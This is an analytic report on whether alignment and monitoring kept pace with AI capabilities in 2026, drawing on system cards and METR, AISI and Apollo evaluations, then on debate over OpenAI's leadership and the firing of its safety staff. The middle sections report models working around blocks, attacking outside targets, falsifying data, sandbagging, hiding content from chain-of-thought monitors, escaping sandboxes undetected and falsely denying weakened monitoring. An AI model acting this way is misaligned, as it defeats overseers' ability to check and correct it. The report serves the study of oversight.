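Constantin points out that OpenAI's two principles don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, more bluntly summarises the principles as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

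Downes is right about the proposal as it stands, since it wouldn't require any lab to do anything differently. In its defence, Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and a company that set that limit itself would be criticized for doing so. They could still have named a provisional limit for OpenAI alone, or said what loss of monitoring would make the company stop. The proposal also lacks an enforcer, which they could have provided by reviving the 2023 idea of an international inspectorate.

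On the same day, Anthropic took a more definite step by announcing a delay and a 14-day waiting period. Two weeks is very little compared with a cap on superintelligence, and waiting makes a model safer only if somebody uses the time to look for problems and can extend the wait if they find any. But Anthropic can keep to the 14 days without its rivals' agreement.

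## Whether alignment was ahead of capabilities by late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten days before Altman wrote that alignment must stay ahead of capabilities. On the company's own tests, Astra misbehaved much less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was harder to monitor. Whether alignment was ahead therefore depends partly on how much weight to give good behaviour when overseers are less able to check it, and also on how fast capabilities were growing.

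### How fast capabilities were growing

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

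The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress was less impressive on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research, where designing good tests is becoming the bottleneck.

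On 22 November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, measured on company code that its base models hadn't seen. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the number OpenAI wants to use for limits on superintelligence. METR calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. For example, if loss had been falling by 0.1 a year, which cuts perplexity by about 10%, then at seven times the speed perplexity would halve each year. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown. A change this large in a long record is hard to dismiss, although better prediction doesn't translate into better work at any fixed rate.

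METR has also studied Anthropic from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Outsiders can't check these findings well because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

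These measurements matter mainly for the rate reading, because safety progress now has more to keep up with. They also matter for the threshold reading, because an agent working on a task that would take a person 27 hours can do far more between human checks than one working on a one-hour task. They don't help with the level reading, which still lacks a common scale.

### Two ways to train for alignment, and how each fails

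*An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published three days after the Astra release, separates goal alignment from value alignment. A model with goal alignment tries to accomplish the goal it is given. A model with value alignment also holds general principles and acts reasonably on them when its goals are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar. Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long term. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had ample goal alignment but too little value alignment.

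He describes two broad ways of training for alignment. One is reinforcement learning in which a grader, usually another AI model, rewards actions that fit a written set of principles. This works well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covered. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of their training.

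The other way uses what a model has already learned from its first stage of training, on text that contains many examples of decent conduct. Developers can add more examples, or steer the model toward the better-behaved characters it has learned to imitate. This can fail when developers then train the model hard on very difficult tasks. The model can learn motivated reasoning, in which it keeps producing thoughts that sound aligned but distorts them to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

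Both weaknesses probably get worse as capabilities grow. More capable agents work in more settings that their training didn't cover, and developers make them more capable largely by training them on harder tasks. This supports the threshold reading's assumption that safety requirements rise with capability, though it doesn't show how steeply.

### Astra's better behaviour

Pachocki calls Astra "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model. Lower figures are better in every row.

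| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or got around a command that a safety reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
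| Received a serious flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Received a minor flag in simulated coding work | 19.46% | 13.62% |

OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after Astra had finished training, so it can't have trained the model on them. Astra also did better than Sol on honesty. Sol misrepresented its work in coding tasks four times as often, and when OpenAI took away a search tool that the task needed, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often.

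The coding figures come from 54,218 real tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agents. OpenAI kept the earlier part of each conversation and had both models produce the next turn in a simulated workspace. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73, each for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret access token and used it to read the company's messages without asking. Astra did worse than Sol in one category, searching for credentials more often.

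This is real improvement, and it counts in OpenAI's favour on the rate reading. But nobody can say whether alignment improved faster than capability. Serious flags fell by about half and worked-around warnings by 70% while task lengths kept doubling, and these numbers have no common scale. Some capability tests are also close to their maximum scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on a hacking benchmark. The next model can hardly improve on these scores, so a ratio of alignment gains to capability gains based on them would rise even if capabilities were growing faster than ever.

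On the threshold reading, whether 0.063% is low enough depends on how many tasks the model runs. That rate is about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks, or more than 600 a day at a million tasks a day. Astra would also produce as many serious flags as Sol if OpenAI ran only 2.15 times as many tasks with it.

Outside testers found more mixed results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious code for other people's software projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. Value alignment, in Pachocki's sense, is meant to cover cases where nobody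 has stated the limit.

AISI found no sabotage when Astra helped with safety research in a simulated AI company. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 runs for Sol.

### Models that suspect a test

In Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. One setting lower, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. If a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, its results are little evidence of how it will behave in real use. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found under these conditions were not substantial evidence of alignment or of misalignment.

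A model's suspicion that its environment is simulated can distort results in either direction. In the AISI exercises, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only targets it knows are fake, the 60 attacks are less alarming than they look. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

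OpenAI tried to remove the effect from its coding comparison. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of those tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This answers the objection well, but only in part, because it doesn't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing that down.

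Another weakness of the comparison is that OpenAI's monitor judged the coding tasks by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less revealing than Sol's. Some of the fall in flags could be because Astra writes less about its misbehaviour. The tests that score actions, such as whether a model attacked a forbidden server, don't have this problem and also show large improvements, so at least part of the fall is probably real.

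### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading these steps, usually with another AI model, to detect bad intentions or plans. OpenAI is counting mainly on this method to check whether alignment training has worked.

The method depends on how OpenAI trains its models. It rewards a model for the result of its reasoning and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself. If trainers punished suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Without that pressure, it has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. OpenAI concealed the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, so that users and product teams wouldn't see it and demand more pleasant reasoning.

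*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Pachocki co-wrote with researchers from several rival companies and AISI, recommended further work on the method but acknowledged that it would miss some misbehaviour. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of monitorability and reported that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more than watching only its actions and outputs.

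By September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing". He gives three reasons:

1. Models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AI systems and use tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these exchanges, so the boundary between supervised and unsupervised text has blurred.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
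3. Better pretraining makes models much more capable without any written reasoning, so there may be nothing to read.

OpenAI's tests of Astra support the second and third reasons. To measure how well a model controls its reasoning, the company gives it a question and an instruction about how to think. For reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window in its reasoning, then gave the correct answer.

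AISI measured what models can do without writing any reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

### How much harder Astra is to monitor

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI scores it by having a monitor judge what a model did and comparing the judgement with the truth. The score depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches and how many innocent cases it clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

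Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor read only its reasoning, and generally also when the monitor read both its reasoning and its actions, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra. Most of the gap came from shorter reasoning, and some of Astra's chains of thought were empty or nearly empty. When Astra reasoned at length, the gap mostly closed.

The way the models described their workarounds also changed in some tests. On impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to say openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI says this is consistent with more motivated reasoning, the failure Pachocki suspected in a rival's model, but doesn't treat it as proof of deliberate concealment.

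Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra was worse at concealment. When testers instructed both models to smuggle out confidential figures, Astra tried to hide them just as much as Sol did, but it usually put them in conspicuous blocks of coded text, whereas Sol used subtler tricks such as acrostics.

The most worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without alerting monitors built to catch that. The AI news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Astra could also sometimes carry out sabotage without triggering the alert that pages OpenAI's security team. But a more sensitive monitor with access to the whole record caught nearly all the sabotage, and OpenAI found no sign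 that Astra can disguise the reasoning it needs as innocent-looking text. A monitor therefore still has a good chance of catching a harmful plan that is hard enough to require written reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra despite its reduced monitorability, arguing that its better alignment mattered more. But developers rely partly on monitoring to learn whether a model is aligned, so when monitoring gets worse, they also have less reason to trust the alignment results. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) compares improving alignment and declining monitorability to a seesaw, which makes them seem more separate than they are. Pachocki writes that the ability to test alignment techniques is currently arguably more important than the techniques themselves.

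The decline also gives one of the few clear results on the rate reading. Between Sol and Astra, monitoring got worse on OpenAI's main measure while capabilities rose, so the ratio of monitoring progress to capabilities progress is negative in any units. Altman's post ten days later rejected letting capabilities get ahead of "alignment and monitoring", though OpenAI had just released a model that did worse on that measure. OpenAI says it won't accept further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but the system card doesn't give the limit.

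### AISI's December report

The trend extends beyond OpenAI. AISI's technical report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

In one experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. No earlier model had reached 15%. The newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the code name Derwent, reached 32%.

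However, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, and AISI excluded these from the 45% figure. Counting every run, it escaped undetected about 16% of the time. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The 45% figure measures how often the model escapes undetected when it tries, and the refusals give some indication of how often it will try. Alignment training can increase refusals, but the monitor is there for cases where alignment fails, and the 45% figure is the relevant one for those cases.

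Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. AISI still thinks monitoring is useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

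These results bear on the threshold reading because a safeguard that was good enough for earlier models may fail with a new one even if nobody has weakened it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, draws the same conclusion from the summer's escapes and argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with capabilities.

### What the incident counts show

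OpenAI has also published cases in which its agents misbehaved outside tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Fortune put the total at 19 by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Typically, an agent worked around a restriction or interpreted an instruction far more broadly than its user intended. A few days later, ABC News reported two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

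The number of incidents can rise without alignment getting worse. If agents misbehave half as often per task but do three times as many tasks, incidents rise by 50%. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will also appear to have more trouble than one that does neither. Most of OpenAI's cases happened before the Astra release, so they are weak evidence about its newest models.

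The count could also be too low. When AISI looked for cheating by frontier models, it called its figures lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. AISI also had its own incident, in which agents took sustained action against real people during a hacking evaluation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several incidents across the sector, so OpenAI's openness can't be the whole explanation.

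On the rate reading, incident counts are nearly useless without the total number of tasks. They are more informative on the threshold reading, because a single case of an agent getting past the safeguards on a real system shows that those safeguards weren't sufficient for that agent in that setting, however many other tasks went well.

### Who can check the results

Most of the evidence that alignment has improved comes from OpenAI, which sells the models and profits from the claim. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's largest comparison because it uses employees' private work. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with an older model's.

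To OpenAI's credit, the system card includes many results that hurt the company's case, including AISI's attacks and Apollo's warning. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to make clearer that a test without failures doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere. The unfavourable findings are more credible than the favourable ones, since a company has little reason to invent evidence that its product is harder to monitor.

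### Pachocki's verdict

In the conclusion of *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says he believes "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs share safety standards.

He is saying that the existing level of safety won't be enough for the models that full-speed scaling would soon produce. He credits Astra with meaningful progress in alignment, but doesn't compare how fast alignment and capabilities are advancing. The words "for much longer" are consistent with the view that safety was still enough in September 2026, at least for systems whose failures people could contain.

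He thinks the best argument for quickly training much more capable models is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI, for example by securing computer networks before attackers reach them. If that is right, stopping would also carry a safety risk. But he wants the AI used for this work to be aligned as well as powerful, and he writes that the need for it must not become an excuse for recklessness. A defensive system that its operators can't monitor would add to the danger.

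Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has some interest in saying this, since the company wants common rules that would also slow its competitors. Still, he was describing a shortfall in his own company's main product line in the week of its biggest release of the year, and he has seen internal results that outsiders haven't. Evidence published since then mostly supports him. METR found in November that capabilities were still accelerating, and AISI found in December that oversight was getting harder at more than one company. On the level reading, nobody can say which is ahead. On the rate reading, alignment gained by some measures, but monitoring lost ground. On the threshold reading, which matters most for keeping control, Pachocki expected the industry to fall short soon unless it slowed down.

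## How supporters and critics read the statements

OpenAI's leaders make the final judgement in almost every procedure the company has for slowing down, so the value of Altman's condition depends partly on whether people should believe him. His supporters and critics have explained his warnings in four main ways, and each suggests different behaviour when acting on a warning would require a sacrifice.

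| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| He means it, and saying it helps | Support for binding rules, and acts that cost OpenAI money |
| The warnings are advertising | Vague warnings that cost nothing and accompany product launches |
| The warnings are a bid for favourable regulation | Support for rules that small rivals can't afford, and resistance to rules that bind OpenAI |
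| He means it, but competition and money win | Safety work that loses out when it gets expensive, especially when no outsider is watching |

Altman's warnings about losing control of AI may be both sincere and good advertising. His and OpenAI's actions are easier to establish than his private beliefs.

### A chief executive who admits the danger

Altman's admirers in 2023 included senators he had asked for regulation. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the May hearing, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs" because he was willing to commit to specific actions. Dick Durbin said at the hearing that he couldn't recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

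Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wanted Altman's signature on the extinction statement for a different reason. He told the New York Times that many people in the field voiced such fears only in private. If every researcher thinks only a few eccentrics are worried, they all keep quiet. Once the heads of the leading companies have signed, a junior researcher or a government minister can raise the subject without looking foolish.

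Some of the best evidence that the warnings had an effect comes from Britain. On 24 May 2023, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. That November, Sunak's government hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded the institute now called AISI, which has since published unflattering results about OpenAI's models. Sunak had other advisers and other reasons to act, but warnings from an industry's own leaders are hard to ignore.

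Outsiders can also hold a company to its public warnings. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, later wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI and cited his 2023 Senate testimony on safety requirements and testing before release.

In 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI labs signed an open letter about being able to control the pace of frontier AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz, who has often criticised OpenAI, called it the most important open letter in years. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he wrote that it made him more hopeful about human survival, partly because it had attracted so much support, which is close to Hendrycks's argument.

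Senator Blumenthal had become less trusting by September 2026. In a letter to OpenAI that month, he called the disclosures about the Hugging Face attack "chilling" (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He also cited reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI may have limited the independent investigation and that the attack was broader than the company had acknowledged.

A 2023 essay in The New Atlantis accepts that Altman is worried but doubts that his openness can achieve what he wants. Altman had told ABC News that "society" should set the rules for AI, perhaps through a document written by governments and international institutions. The essay imagines Thomas Newcomen calling a summit in 1712 to decide how the world should use his steam engine. Monarchs and peasants would attend, but none could foresee the industrial revolution. The essay argues that democratic deliberation is slow,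 that people do it badly when they haven't yet seen the problem, and that the inventor keeps building in the meantime.

OpenAI's policy of gradual release partly answers this, because it lets people see each system before the next one arrives, but it doesn't make governments act any faster. When ABC's interviewer asked Altman whether he would push a button to stop AI if there were a 5% chance of it ending the world, he replied, "I would push a button to slow it down." He already has some power to slow AI down, and the other three explanations are largely about why he has used it so little.

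### Warnings as advertising

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, are among the best-known critics of warnings that AI could cause human extinction. With Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, they responded to the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. They said "fearmongering and AI hype" were drawing attention away from harms companies were already causing, such as exploitation of workers, taking of data, spread of synthetic media and concentration of power. They wanted regulators to require transparency and make companies answer for what their products do.

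Bender had already attacked *Planning for AGI and beyond* on Twitter, denying that OpenAI was really building AGI or was entitled to decide what benefits humanity. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise salvation through AI and people who predict doom both promote the same picture of an all-powerful technology.

Warnings of catastrophe can serve a commercial purpose, because a company that says its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Nobody can yet test a claim about future danger, whereas admitting to a present harm can lead to lawsuits. In January 2023, the same month Altman warned of "lights out for all of us", TIME reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for an OpenAI safety filter. Altman's warnings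 from that year don't mention such workers.

The timing of the 2026 warnings also fits this explanation. OpenAI declared an "AGI era" when it launched Astra, and within ten days both Pachocki and Altman had published warnings about the technology. That May, Ortutay and O'Brien of the Associated Press reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026) that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and that it, Anthropic and Musk's AI company were all moving toward selling shares to the public.

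But Altman wrote about the danger in February 2015, when he had no AI product to sell. Many other people with no AI product to sell share the fear. The New Atlantis cites a 2022 survey in which experts gave a median probability of 10% that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Some insiders also make statements that would be bad marketing. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%.

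Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate harms. Legislators with time for only one AI bill may still have to choose which to address.

Advertising most plausibly explains Altman's loose remarks of 2023, in which he named no mechanism and asked nothing of OpenAI. It explains much less about 2026, when OpenAI published evidence that its newest model was harder to monitor.

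### Warnings as a bid for favourable rules

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". He said they were creating fear of human extinction as a result, and that lobbyists used this fear to argue for damaging laws. The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic by name of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms get rules written for their own benefit.

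Licences can burden small companies more than large ones because much of their cost is fixed. Suppose the tests, lawyers and paperwork for a licence cost $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half of its revenue.

Altman's 2023 proposals tried to avoid this by covering only the most powerful models, so a start-up with a small model would have been exempt. The exemption would have helped Meta, LeCun's employer, less because it was publishing the weights of large models and couldn't have recalled them if it lost a licence. Meta therefore had its own commercial reason to oppose licensing.

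Altman's later record is a better test, because lawmakers began to propose rules that would have bound OpenAI:

- In the same week as the 22 May post, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. In June 2023 TIME published documents showing that the company had lobbied EU officials the year before against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk.
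- In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. The governor vetoed it.
- In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead. He had asked another committee for licensing two years earlier.
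- In September 2026, as OpenAI's leaders called for shared restraint, the New York legislator Alex Bores accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Axios quotes him saying that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

Bores isn't neutral, since a political committee that Brockman helped fund had campaigned against him. But the February 2023 post called for independent audits before release, and SB 1047 would have required outside audits.

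This history counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted to burden small rivals. SB 1047 would have spared start-ups and applied to OpenAI and a few competitors, so a company trying to shut out newcomers had little reason to oppose it. The record fits a simpler kind of self-interest, in which OpenAI supports regulation in general but resists particular laws. During the SB 1047 fight, former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders wrote of Altman that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

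OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for the most advanced AI and that a state law could drive companies out of California. A single national standard would be easier to follow than fifty state ones, but this doesn't explain why Altman opposed federal approval in 2025. He may have changed his mind about licensing, or decided that competition with China had become more urgent. His proposals of late 2026 are closer to those of 2023, but no binding bill based on them exists yet for OpenAI to support or oppose.

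### Sincere, but overruled by competition and money

Several people who worked on safety at OpenAI say the company took the danger seriously but gradually gave it less weight. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said that the company's communications and lobbying teams increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. Leike had made a similar complaint when he resigned, saying that products were taking priority.

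Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her it would dissolve the team. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in May 2026, in the trial of his lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that the company had come to focus less on research and more on products, and that it would be difficult to achieve the mission without the kind of work her team did.

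OpenAI's lawyer asked her about computing power, which the company says it can only afford by selling products. She agreed that commercial AI needed huge amounts of it, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She is right if the mission can succeed without OpenAI building the strongest models, but Altman argues that only a company at the front can influence how AGI turns out.

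A larger group of former employees opposed the corporate restructuring. In *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, Goldman reports that they considered the plan a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission. Their concern is easy to understand given the money involved. By the time of the trial, the nonprofit's share of the company was worth an estimated $200 billion, and every product delay puts some of that value at risk.

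This explanation can account for almost anything, because a pause can be read as a sign that Altman is sincere and a release as a sign that he was overruled. It becomes testable only if it makes the narrower prediction that safety work will lose out when it is costly and few outsiders can see the result. The Superalignment team's shortage of computing power fits that prediction closely, since the public learned of it only after the team was gone. OpenAI's halt to its largest training run in summer 2026 fits less well, though by then Hugging Face had made the attack public.

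None of these employees can vouch for Altman's private motives. Two of the directors who dismissed him in 2023 doubted that he was telling them the truth.

### The board's removal of Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Nearly all the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the directors resigned, and he was back within five days. Press reports at the time linked the dismissal to disputes over AI safety, and some linked it to a supposed research breakthrough called Q*.

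The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal, examining more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people, including former directors. According to the summary published by OpenAI, the decision resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the board and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. The firm found that the directors had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns.

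The directors also say the issue was trust. Helen Toner, who lost her seat when Altman returned, said in May 2024 that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident. After years of this, she said, she and the other three directors who voted to dismiss him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). She also said he had lied to other directors to try to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's. Sutskever, who voted with her, has testified that he thought it close to inappropriate for a director to publish that paper, and that at one point he supported asking her to leave.

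The Musk trial put much of this evidence before a jury:

- Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.
- Tasha McCauley, another former director, said that the board had doubted Altman's word and had wondered whether it was really overseeing the company, at a time when the stakes for safety were about to rise.
- Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He later signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and said he did so to save the company.
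- Mira Murati, the former technology chief, said that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos". But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she still wanted him to remain chief executive, because she feared the company would fall apart.

Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court.

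The most specific safety allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI announced that November. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told colleagues it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that no board could accept such conduct if it happened. Sutskever's memo included a related complaint, but when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in 2025, he said he had heard it from Murati. He had not checked it with the other executive involved, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

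The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI took two hours to decide that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint, Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

WilmerHale's finding and the directors' testimony are compatible. The board had not concluded that a product was dangerous or that development was too fast. But the nonprofit's directors were supposed to override the company when safety required it, and they needed accurate information from its chief executive to do that. Losing trust in him was therefore a safety problem, even if no dispute about safety had caused it. OpenAI has published only a short summary of WilmerHale's review, so outsiders can't see how the lawyers separated the loss of trust from concerns about safety.

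### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. All three worked on things Altman had publicly asked for weeks earlier. Tomek Korbak had studied why Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and was METR's technical contact when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. Jasmine Wang helped lead the programme on safety cases and, according to the three, coined the term "pacing".

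OpenAI said at first that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and that its work required a high degree of trust. It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but has not disclosed what any of the three did.

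The researchers replied in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts:

- Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He received nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't act. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
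- Balesni says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents with other companies, kept his managers informed, and believed that senior leaders supported the work. He thinks OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

They also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about the technique behind Astra and its effect on monitoring. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit models that can't be monitored.

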